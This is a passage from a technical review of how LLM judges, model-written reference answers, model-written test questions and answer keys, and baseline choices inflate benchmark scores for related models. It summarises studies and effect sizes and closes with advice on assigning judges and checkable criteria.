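| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku wrongly passed the same share of their own failures. GPT-5's ratio is twelve times as large because the ratio divides that share by the share wrongly passed for unrelated models, which was very small for GPT-5. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is far below GPT-OSS's, but its difference in percentage points is larger.

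GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests and wrongly passed 128 of those failures. Despite the ratio of 20, this would raise its own score by only about 2.3 points, which is still enough to reverse a close ranking.

A model may pass its own faulty code because it misreads the problem the same way when judging as it did when writing, rather than from favouritism in the ordinary sense. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. To test the role of difficulty, Pombal and colleagues kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. Harder tests therefore don't fully explain the gap, but repeated misreading would produce the same result. The score is too high whether the cause is misreading or favouritism.

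GPT-5 was also 11.9 times as likely to pass failures by GPT-OSS-120B, a related model, as failures by unrelated models. When GPT-OSS-120B judged GPT-5, the ratio was 9.0.

The results on IFEval are much weaker. Eleven of the twelve self-preference ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and only two were clearly distinguishable from 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.47, but it had failed only 32 instructions and wrongly marked seven of those as passed. Its confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data are compatible with either strong self-preference or the opposite.

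A more accurate judge does not necessarily have a lower ratio. When Pombal and colleagues explicitly set Claude Sonnet's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### Medical answers without a known truth

The same study used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria. A program can't check most of these criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, in place of ground truth. They measured how far each judge's total score for a model was from this reference, then subtracted the judge's average error over all models.

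Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and its two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points but underrated GPT-OSS by 1.5. Five of the twelve models underrated themselves by this measure, so Pombal and colleagues' description of a clear pattern of self-preference is too strong.

The two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the reference may be slightly too low for GPT-5. The majority vote isn't neutral either, because GPT-OSS was one of the five voters. When the researchers rebuilt the vote without the judge's own family, GPT-5's overestimation ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

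### Adjusting for quality scores

When neither a program nor an answer key can settle quality, an evaluator can estimate it with human ratings. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored every answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models then judged the answers. The researchers fitted this regression to the judges' scores:

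$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + s_j\,[\text{own}] + r_F\,[\text{relative}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is judge $j$'s score and $S$ is the average human score for the same answer. $\delta_j$ measures the judge's leniency, $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human scores, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between criteria. Each term in brackets is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. $s_j$ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human score, and $r_F$ is the extra credit it gives an answer from another model in its family.

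In an illustrative example from the study, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $s_j$ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge scores another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and both the GPT and Claude families favoured answers from related models. Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour related models, and Llama 3 8B significantly underrated its own answers. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1, which is about the size of the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

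If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, the regression can count part of a strong model's quality as self-preference. That could help explain why GPT-4o looks biased in its own favour and Llama 3 8B against itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of model judges from another family. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because those judges can miss the same differences.

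*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three models instead of people: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is from the families under test. The paper's DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer minus the share in which the panel prefers the judge's answer.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score is the difference between these rates, −2.2 points. Using Llama's judgments as the baseline instead of the panel's would suggest that Qwen favours itself by 2.3 points, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

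Chen and colleagues conclude that small models favour themselves more. Paired with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B has a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B has one of 2.1. But random choice would be a simpler explanation for a very small judge's high score. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers half the time, so if the panel preferred those answers only 8% of the time, the judge would have a DBG score of 42 without favouring itself. The 0.5B model is a bad judge either way, but its score isn't good evidence of self-preference.

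The panel also makes errors. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. A DBG score of two or three points could therefore result from the panel's errors.

### Evidence against a general bias

Some self-preference is deserved because the model's own answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen et al., 2025) tested this using tasks with checkable answers. According to Chae and colleagues, stronger models preferred themselves more, but largely because their answers were better. Pombal and colleagues add that judges in that study still tended to favour themselves when their own answer was objectively worse.

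The exceptions also aren't consistent by family. On HealthBench, both Llama 4 judges had overestimation ratios well below 1 for themselves and for each other, and the Claude judges' ratios were slightly below 1. On LiveCodeBench, all four judges' ratios were significantly above 1. An evaluator who finds no bias in a judge on one task can't assume that the judge is unbiased on another.

The strongest contrary result comes from Chae and colleagues' selection task, which had no written style to influence the judges. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden.

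Before any correction, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The researchers then controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, which left a self-preference of 0.181 points across all ten judges. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

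Chae and colleagues excluded those two judges because at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion fell on two adjacent scores. A judge that gives all responses nearly the same score will overrate its own if they are weak, just as a random judge would in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

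An average near zero can hide biases in individual judges. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, the average across all ten judges was not significant, but the judges differed considerably. The result also can't show that judges are fair to ordinary written answers, because the task was designed to remove the wording that a related judge might favor.

In a further experiment, telling a judge who made a selection changed the score it gave. The same selections averaged about 4.9 when the prompt labeled them as the judge's own and 4.5 when it labeled them as another language model's. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Revealing authorship in an evaluation can therefore add a bias that the text alone would not have caused.

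### Whether similarity predicts favour

Documented kinship would matter less if evaluators could predict the bias by measuring how similar two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarity measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions and in effect gives extra weight to shared mistakes.

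The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

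Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If these two agree on 75%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the share of its answers that the judge marked correct averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble capable judges, so some of this correlation reflects real quality. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were still significant.

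For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

CAPA looks useful for choosing a judge to check whether answers are true, because a judge that shares a candidate's factual error will mark that error correct. It's less clear that CAPA would predict a judge's preference between two well-written essays, where shared factual errors matter less. The correlations also compare candidates within each judge, so they depend on how well multiple-choice accuracy approximates the quality of free-text answers.

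*Who Judges Matters* compared the meaning and general style of texts using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries produced by another model. It found no detectable relation between this similarity and a judge's support ($p = 0.91$). Embeddings can miss features such as headings, lists and hedging, so the result doesn't rule out that these affect support.

The probability the judge assigned to the text was a much better predictor. Judges gave the tokens of answers from their own family a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, related judges went from 35% more favourable to 12% more favourable, which was still statistically significant.

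The 61% does not measure how much of the family preference familiarity causes. Clear, conventional writing might be both easier to predict and better, and coefficients in this kind of regression can change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. Testing whether familiarity is the cause would require making text more or less predictable to a judge without changing its quality.

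Pombal and colleagues found less support for the familiarity explanation. They sorted answers into quarters by how predictable they were to each of nine open judges. In the most predictable quarter, the average overestimation ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. But a judge's own answers may be the most predictable ones even within that quarter, so the comparison controls for familiarity only roughly.

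Changing the text gives more direct evidence. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same attractive style, the DBG score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers, which would lower an undiscriminating judge's DBG score even if style had no effect.

Recognition is another possible cause. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. But the causation could run the other way, because a judge might be more willing to claim code that it thinks is correct. Recognition also can't easily explain preference leakage, because judges couldn't recognise their student models' answers in Li and colleagues' experiments.

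None of these measures yet predicts how many points a particular judge will add to a related model's score. Similarity and likelihood can help an evaluator decide which judges to test first, but measuring the size of the bias requires comparing judges' scores on the same answers.

### Effect sizes

The estimates below use different units, so they can't be averaged. Each range covers the judges or families in a study. Negative values, or ratios below 1, mean the judge was harsher on itself or its relatives.

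| Study | Measure | Own answers | Relatives' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Points out of 100 left after subtracting other judges' gap | Not measured | 2.0 (OpenAI), 2.6 (DeepSeek) |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Percentage points of support, compared with other judges | Not measured | 3.4 to 8.4 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Percentage points of answers marked correct, leniency not removed | −4.4 to 16.3 | −6.2 to 11.5 |
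| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Overestimation ratio | 0.83 to 20.15 | 0.94 to 11.91 |
| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval | Overestimation ratio | 0.98 to 1.47 | 1.03 to 1.50 |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Points out of 100, compared with a five-judge vote | −2.1 to 10.9 | −2.8 to 8.5 |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Score from 0 to 1, adjusted for human ratings | About 0.02 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive for GPT and Claude, none found for Llama and Mistral |
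| Chen and colleagues | DBG score in percentage points, Qwen2.5 judges against Llama 3.1 70B | −2.2 (72B), 2.1 (14B), 41.7 (0.5B) | Not measured |
| Chae and colleagues | Points on a scale from 1 to 7, authorship hidden | 0.003 (eight judges), 0.181 (all ten) | Not measured |
| Goel and colleagues | Correlation between similarity and judge's score, adjusted for accuracy | Not measured separately | 0.35 to 0.65, across related and unrelated models |

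## Inflation from model-written references, test questions and baselines

Scores can be inflated even when no judge is related to the model being tested, because a related model may have written the reference answers, the test questions or the baseline's answers. Researchers have measured these effects much less thoroughly than judge bias, and only a few experiments change who wrote a text while keeping everything else fixed.

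### Reference answers

Many automatic metrics score an answer by how many word or character sequences it shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is "Tides rise and fall because the Moon pulls on the oceans." Here are two correct answers, with the share of their two-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

- "Tides rise and fall because the Moon attracts the oceans": 7 of 9, or 78%.
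- "The sea goes up and down as the Moon draws it": 1 of 10, or 10%.

A model related to the one that wrote the reference is more likely to word its answer like the reference. A judge that reads the reference can then favor that model unfairly if it treats different wording as an error. *REBEAL* (2026) cites evidence that language models judging translations rely too much on the reference and too little on the original text.

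Translation researchers call this reference bias. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes it as suspected inflation of scores for translations that happen to resemble the reference. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) explores one remedy, which is to have people paraphrase the references so that metrics no longer give higher scores to output in the references' usual style.

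Even a human reference can derive from a model's output, because translators often correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch. *StalePO* (2026) compared 24,220 such corrections, from English to Hindi, with the original drafts, which came from an older system, and with new translations by GPT-OSS-120B. It found that 55.3% of the corrections were closer to the old draft, 2.3 times as many as were closer to the new translation. A model fine-tuned on such corrections then scored 8.4 points above the base model on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the references that runs from 0 to 100. The references were corrections of the same kind, so the gain is little evidence of better quality. Evaluators should therefore find out what text, if any, the human writers of a reference worked from.

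The cleanest experiment on who wrote the references comes from Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026), in *Khmer PFGen-Bench*. A native speaker of Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, wrote 50 questions on school subjects. Nine models from nine families supplied 18,274 reference answers. The scoring method, which Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, had developed for Japanese, uses no judge. It averages three parts:

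- **Fluency** takes every sequence of one to ten characters in the answer and adds up the shares of references that contain each one.
- **Truthfulness** is roughly the share of the answer covered by three-character sequences that occur in at least 2% of the references. Despite its name, it doesn't check facts.
- **Helpfulness** checks for keywords taken from the native speaker's own answers, so it doesn't depend on the models' references.

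Loem and colleagues built a smaller pool with ten references per question from each of four families, then replaced one family's references with those of an outside family. The model that had written the removed references lost about 0.03 to 0.05 points, on a benchmark where the best model scores 0.875. Replacing some other family's references changed scores by less than 0.01. The bonus also extends to the author's relatives, since models that had written no references scored lower when a relative's were removed, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

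They also compared scores on the full benchmark with and without each model's own references. The table shows the top six models.

| Model | Wrote references | Score without its own references | Score with them | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1st to 2nd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.853 | 0.853 | 2nd to 5th |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 0.846 | 0.887 | 3rd to 1st |
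| GPT-6 Sol | No | 0.837 | 0.837 | 4th to 6th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.832 | 0.857 | 5th to 4th |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.815 | 0.859 | 6th to 3rd |

All nine models that wrote references scored higher, by 0.014 to 0.044, and Claude Opus 5 moved ahead of its successor. The keyword part of the score can't have contributed, so Opus 5's fluency and truthfulness scores must have risen by an average of 0.066. Each model wrote only a fraction of the references, so a benchmark whose references all came from one model would probably inflate that model's score more.

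The published leaderboard scores each model without the references it wrote but keeps those written by related models, so Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 may still have a small advantage. Loem and colleagues also tried leaving out references from the model's whole family, and the order changed little among the models that wrote references or among those that didn't.

It's harder to say whether the bonus is ever deserved. A native speaker rated 240 answers from six models, and the metric ranked the models in nearly the same order. But among answers from the four strongest models, the metric agreed with the speaker on only 59.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the six models had written references, so the ratings don't show which of a reference-writing model's two scores is more accurate.

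There is less evidence on judges that read a reference. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, normally gives the judge human-written references. Its developers tested replacing these with texts by DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured the system-level correlation. Judging by the published labels, DeepSeek and Gemini each served as judge, with three scoring methods.

| References by | DeepSeek as judge | Gemini as judge |
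|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.16 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.55 |

DeepSeek's references gave the worst results when DeepSeek was the judge, but the best of any model's when Gemini was the judge. So the references weren't simply bad, and the problem may be using the same model to write the references and to judge. Only DeepSeek filled both roles, since Gemini wrote no references. *HoWToBench* concludes that human references work best, but with DeepSeek as judge, references from o3-mini and Claude did better than human ones under every scoring method.

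A model-written reference can still be better than none. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B judged pairs of answers with 80.3% accuracy without a reference, 83.4% with references by Tulu 2 7B and 85.0% with references by Mistral Nemo 12B, both much smaller models. References from each of the frontier models tested also helped a group of 11 open judges. But judges can become more accurate on average and still favor models related to the reference's author. The study also had judges compare each pair several times, with a different model's reference each time, and take a vote, which should dilute any one author's influence.

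### Test questions

A test can favour the model that wrote it even if neither that model nor a related one scores the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three then translated every text. The researchers ranked the translations of each text from best to worst by score.

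Let $\theta_{i,o}$ be model $i$'s average place on the benchmark that model $o$ created, and let $|M|$ be the number of models. The bias is

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means a model does better on its own benchmark than on the other models' benchmarks. Each model in the table both wrote the texts and judged the translations. The results are averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

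| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on both of the others.

To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate translation metric, and found a bias of −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. GPT's bias is equivalent to moving up one place on about a quarter of the texts. When the models only judged, using texts that people had written, the bias was −0.30 to −0.44. The effects of writing and judging don't simply add up, since GPT's bias was larger from judging alone than from doing both, though on different texts.

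One possible cause, which Xu and colleagues call translatability bias, is that a model avoids writing texts it can't translate. Their original prompt asked for a text together with a reference translation. When they asked for the text alone, the translations got worse. Gemini's error score on Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49, while GPT's rose only from 4.76 to 5.33. Asking for a translation therefore seems to make the texts easier, but this would inflate the rank of the model that wrote them only if they became easier for that model than for its rivals. The self-bias also remained when the models wrote only the texts, at −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT and −0.76 for Claude on Bemba.

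The models' phrasing is another possible explanation. Each model's texts shared more character sequences with its own texts on other topics than with other models' texts. At the extreme, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's got stuck in repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini translated the text as a normal sentence about "various other activities".

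Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own broken text better than other models do, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the published percentages, Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, while GPT did so for 8 of them and Claude for 4 or 5. That difference is too small to explain much of the bias.

Kurdish was an exception for Gemini, whose bias there was 0.005. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that models have more Kurdish text to learn from and so write it with more variety. This doesn't explain why GPT and Claude still favoured themselves on Kurdish, by 0.15 and 0.425 places.

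The bias was also small when the models wrote in English. It never exceeded 0.15 places for translation from English into Bemba or Aymara. On open-ended English prompts it was −0.02 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, but −0.21 for GPT. GPT's benchmark also gave the other two models better places than usual, so about half of GPT's figure may be a benefit that all three models shared. A small bias is less reassuring for Chinese-to-English translation, where every model scored above 5.5 out of 6 on every benchmark, which left almost no room for bias to show.

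As a partial remedy, Xu and colleagues took each set of 200 texts and kept only the 50 that least resembled the author's other texts. The fair comparison is with 50 texts chosen at random.

| Who scored the translations | Texts kept | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate metric | Random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Separate metric | Most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| The author of the texts | Random | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.62 |
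| The author of the texts | Most varied | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Filtering helps somewhat when a separate metric does the scoring, but when the author model is also the judge, filtering makes a clear difference only for Gemini. An evaluator would gain more by not using the author model as the judge.

These results are for models scored on benchmarks they wrote themselves. On Bemba, the benchmarks written by the same three models also all ranked three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, in the same order. A model-written benchmark therefore seems safer when the model that wrote it isn't being evaluated. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemma had no clear advantage on Gemini's benchmark, where its average rank was 1.13, compared with 1.11 on GPT's and 1.16 on Claude's. An advantage would have been hard to see, though, because Gemma was so close to first place on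 all three. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a student does unusually well on its teacher's questions.

### Wrong answer keys

A model that writes a test often writes the answer key too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, separated the effect of the key from the effect of the questions. They used seven models and two human-made benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for language understanding. Since tests differ in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on each test by the average accuracy of all seven. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on the human-made one. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and exactly the average on the human-made test has a self-bias of 0.10.

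They then had each model supply one ingredient at a time:

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

To isolate the effect of question content, the researchers needed a neutral party to reword and answer thousands of model-written questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people, so the question-content row is less certain. The answer-key row uses only human-written questions and changes only who answered them, so it also tests the effect of who wrote the references. The three separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap.

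Errors in an answer key favor the model that wrote it, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model writes the key for 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it then takes the test, gives the same 80 right answers and repeats 15 of its mistakes, it scores 95. An equally accurate model that makes unrelated mistakes would match the key on about 64 of the 80 correctly keyed questions and lose marks for its right answers to the other 20. It would score about 30 points lower.

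Models related to the one that wrote the answer key should also benefit. The Stemma experiments showed that a fine-tuned model can inherit many of the original model's mistakes, and a key written by the original would count those mistakes as correct.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy uses several models to write the test:

1. The models share their lists of topics and other question attributes, and each writes questions from the combined list.
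2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
3. Every model answers every question, and the author reviews its key against all the answers and their reasoning.
4. The final benchmark draws more questions from authors whose tests rank the models much as the combined benchmark does. The weights start out equal, and the program recalculates them until they settle.

This cut self-bias to nearly zero and raised the average correlation with the human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The last step assumes that the authors' biases differ. If most of them came from one family, the program could treat their shared bias as the correct result and give less weight to the one independent author.

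### A test that keeps its author's failures

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no family advantage. In its method, ATAD, a model writes a problem with one right answer, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph. The same model checks whether the problem is fair and then tries to solve it. If it succeeds, it writes a harder version, and the first version it fails to solve goes into the benchmark. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 700 problems, and twelve models took all four tests.

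The paper's bias index is the average accuracy of the model family that wrote the test minus that of all other models, in percentage points. The published values are close to zero, but recalculating them from the paper's own accuracies gives very different results. The last column below also subtracts the family's average lead on the other three tests, because a strong family would score well on any test.

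| Author of the test | Published index | Recalculated from accuracies | Minus the family's usual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.2 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | −9.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

Two families do better than usual on their relative's test and two do worse. Each family has only two to four models, and two of the twelve models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored so low on most tasks that they distort their families' averages. The data therefore show no consistent family advantage, but they can't rule out an advantage of several points.

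Objective answers can't fully explain this, because Yuan and colleagues found self-bias on objective questions too. A likelier explanation is that ATAD keeps problems that their author fails, which works against the author. If the author repeats a mistake in its own key, ATAD counts the problem as solved and requests a harder one, which should remove many of the wrong keys that would help the author most.

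The accuracies before and after selection fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each had the highest accuracy of the twelve models on their own first drafts, but no author came first on its own test after selection. The two effects may not cancel exactly, though, and selection could leave a test unfairly hard for its author.

### Baseline models

The choice of baseline can distort a pairwise benchmark even without kinship. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges making more than 850,000 comparisons in total. It compared the model ranking produced with each baseline to LMArena's human ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

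Across the five judges, correlation with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best. The drop was largest for GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.505 to 0.200, which means its rankings went from agreeing with people on about 75% of model pairs to about 60%. The choice of baseline affected the correlation at least as much as the choice among these judges.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were little help in ranking the others. With o3 as the baseline, an average pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the best baseline.

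A bad baseline therefore wastes data. If one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models' verdicts differ, an evaluator needs about 617 such prompts to detect its lead. With o3 as the baseline, getting that many takes 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline from the middle of the expected ranking. With only three candidates, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside baseline.

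Kinship between the baseline and the judge is a separate problem, which should mostly affect the size of the win rates. Suppose a judge gives its relatives an extra eight points. Candidate A is unrelated to the judge and deserves to beat the baseline 55% of the time. Candidate B is a relative of the judge and deserves 50%. If the extra points simply add up, the judge would report these win rates:

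| Baseline | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the judge | 55% | 58% |
| Related to the judge | 47% | 50% |

B wrongly ranks above A in both rows because B is related to the judge. Changing the baseline lowers both win rates by eight points but leaves the order the same. However, it changes whether A beats the baseline, which matters if the developer wants to advertise that A does.

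A correlation between rankings can't detect a uniform shift like this. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, using its relative DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline gave a correlation of 0.486 with the human ranking, almost the same as the average of 0.480 across all baselines. This suggests that a related baseline doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the candidates' win rates were too low.

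A baseline may also be related to a candidate but not to the judge. If the candidate was trained on the baseline's answers, their writing may be so similar that the judge often declares a tie or picks at random. This would pull the candidate's win rate towards 50%, raising it if the candidate is weaker than the baseline and lowering it if the candidate is stronger. The baseline study didn't test this.

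An evaluator could measure the effect of a related baseline by keeping the judge and candidates fixed and changing only the baseline, using a relative of the judge in one run and an unrelated model in the other. The two baselines should be equally good according to human votes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 judgments, including Qwen judges' verdicts on both Qwen and unrelated baselines, so a first estimate wouldn't require new data.

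## Choosing judges and criteria before the evaluation

An evaluator can prevent some score inflation by assigning the scoring before any candidate answers a question. After finding out which models are related, the evaluator can assign some criteria to a program and choose judges for the rest.

### A table of every role

The table lists the model in each role, its relation to each candidate, and how good the evidence is. "Documented" means a developer has stated the relation, a public dataset records it, or full training records rule one out. "Inferred" means an audit or a provider's logs suggest a relation. "Unknown" means nobody has looked or a search found nothing, so the models may still be related.

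In this invented example, Candidate A is the evaluator's own model, a Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers. Candidate B is a public Qwen model that another company trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Candidate C is a commercial model whose developer discloses nothing, but whose text resembles Claude's.

| Role | Model | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Differs | GPT-4o (documented) | DeepSeek-R1 (documented) | Claude (inferred) |
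| Test questions and reference answers | People | No relation (documented) | No relation (documented) | No relation (documented) |
| Scoring criteria | GPT-5 | Teacher's family (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Teacher's family (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No relation (documented) | Unknown | Teacher's family (inferred) |
| Judge | Qwen3 235B | No relation (documented) | Base model's family (documented) | Unknown |
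| Baseline model | Llama 4 Maverick | Base model's family (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |

GPT-5 writes the criteria and also judges by them, and it is from the same model family as A's teacher. The evaluator can fix the criteria by having people write them, but the judging is harder to fix because each judge is related to at least one candidate.

Checking documented relations takes only reading time. A lineage audit takes much more work, so it's worth running only if the result could change the evaluation's design. Whether C learned from Claude matters much more if Claude would be the only judge than if it would be one of several. If the evaluator can't avoid every relative, the judges to drop first are a candidate's own teacher and that teacher's other students, since more distant relatives caused less preference leakage.

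### Criteria that a program can check

Kinship can't bias the scores of a program that checks answers, and such a program is often more accurate than a model judge. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve model judges on IFEval, whose instructions a short script can check, and the judges were right only 81% to 91% of the time.

In most tasks, a program can check some of the criteria and a judge can assess the rest. If the prompt asks for a product description that appeals to cyclists, is under 100 words, and is in a fixed file format, a program can check the length and format, and the judge only has to assess the appeal.

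The checks take time to write, and a crude check can also be unfair. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) scored answers by searching them for the reference answer. This marked down models from Cohere, the researchers' own company, because those models tended to write dates in the British or Canadian style and the references used the American one. The evaluator should therefore test each check on correct answers from several models before using it.

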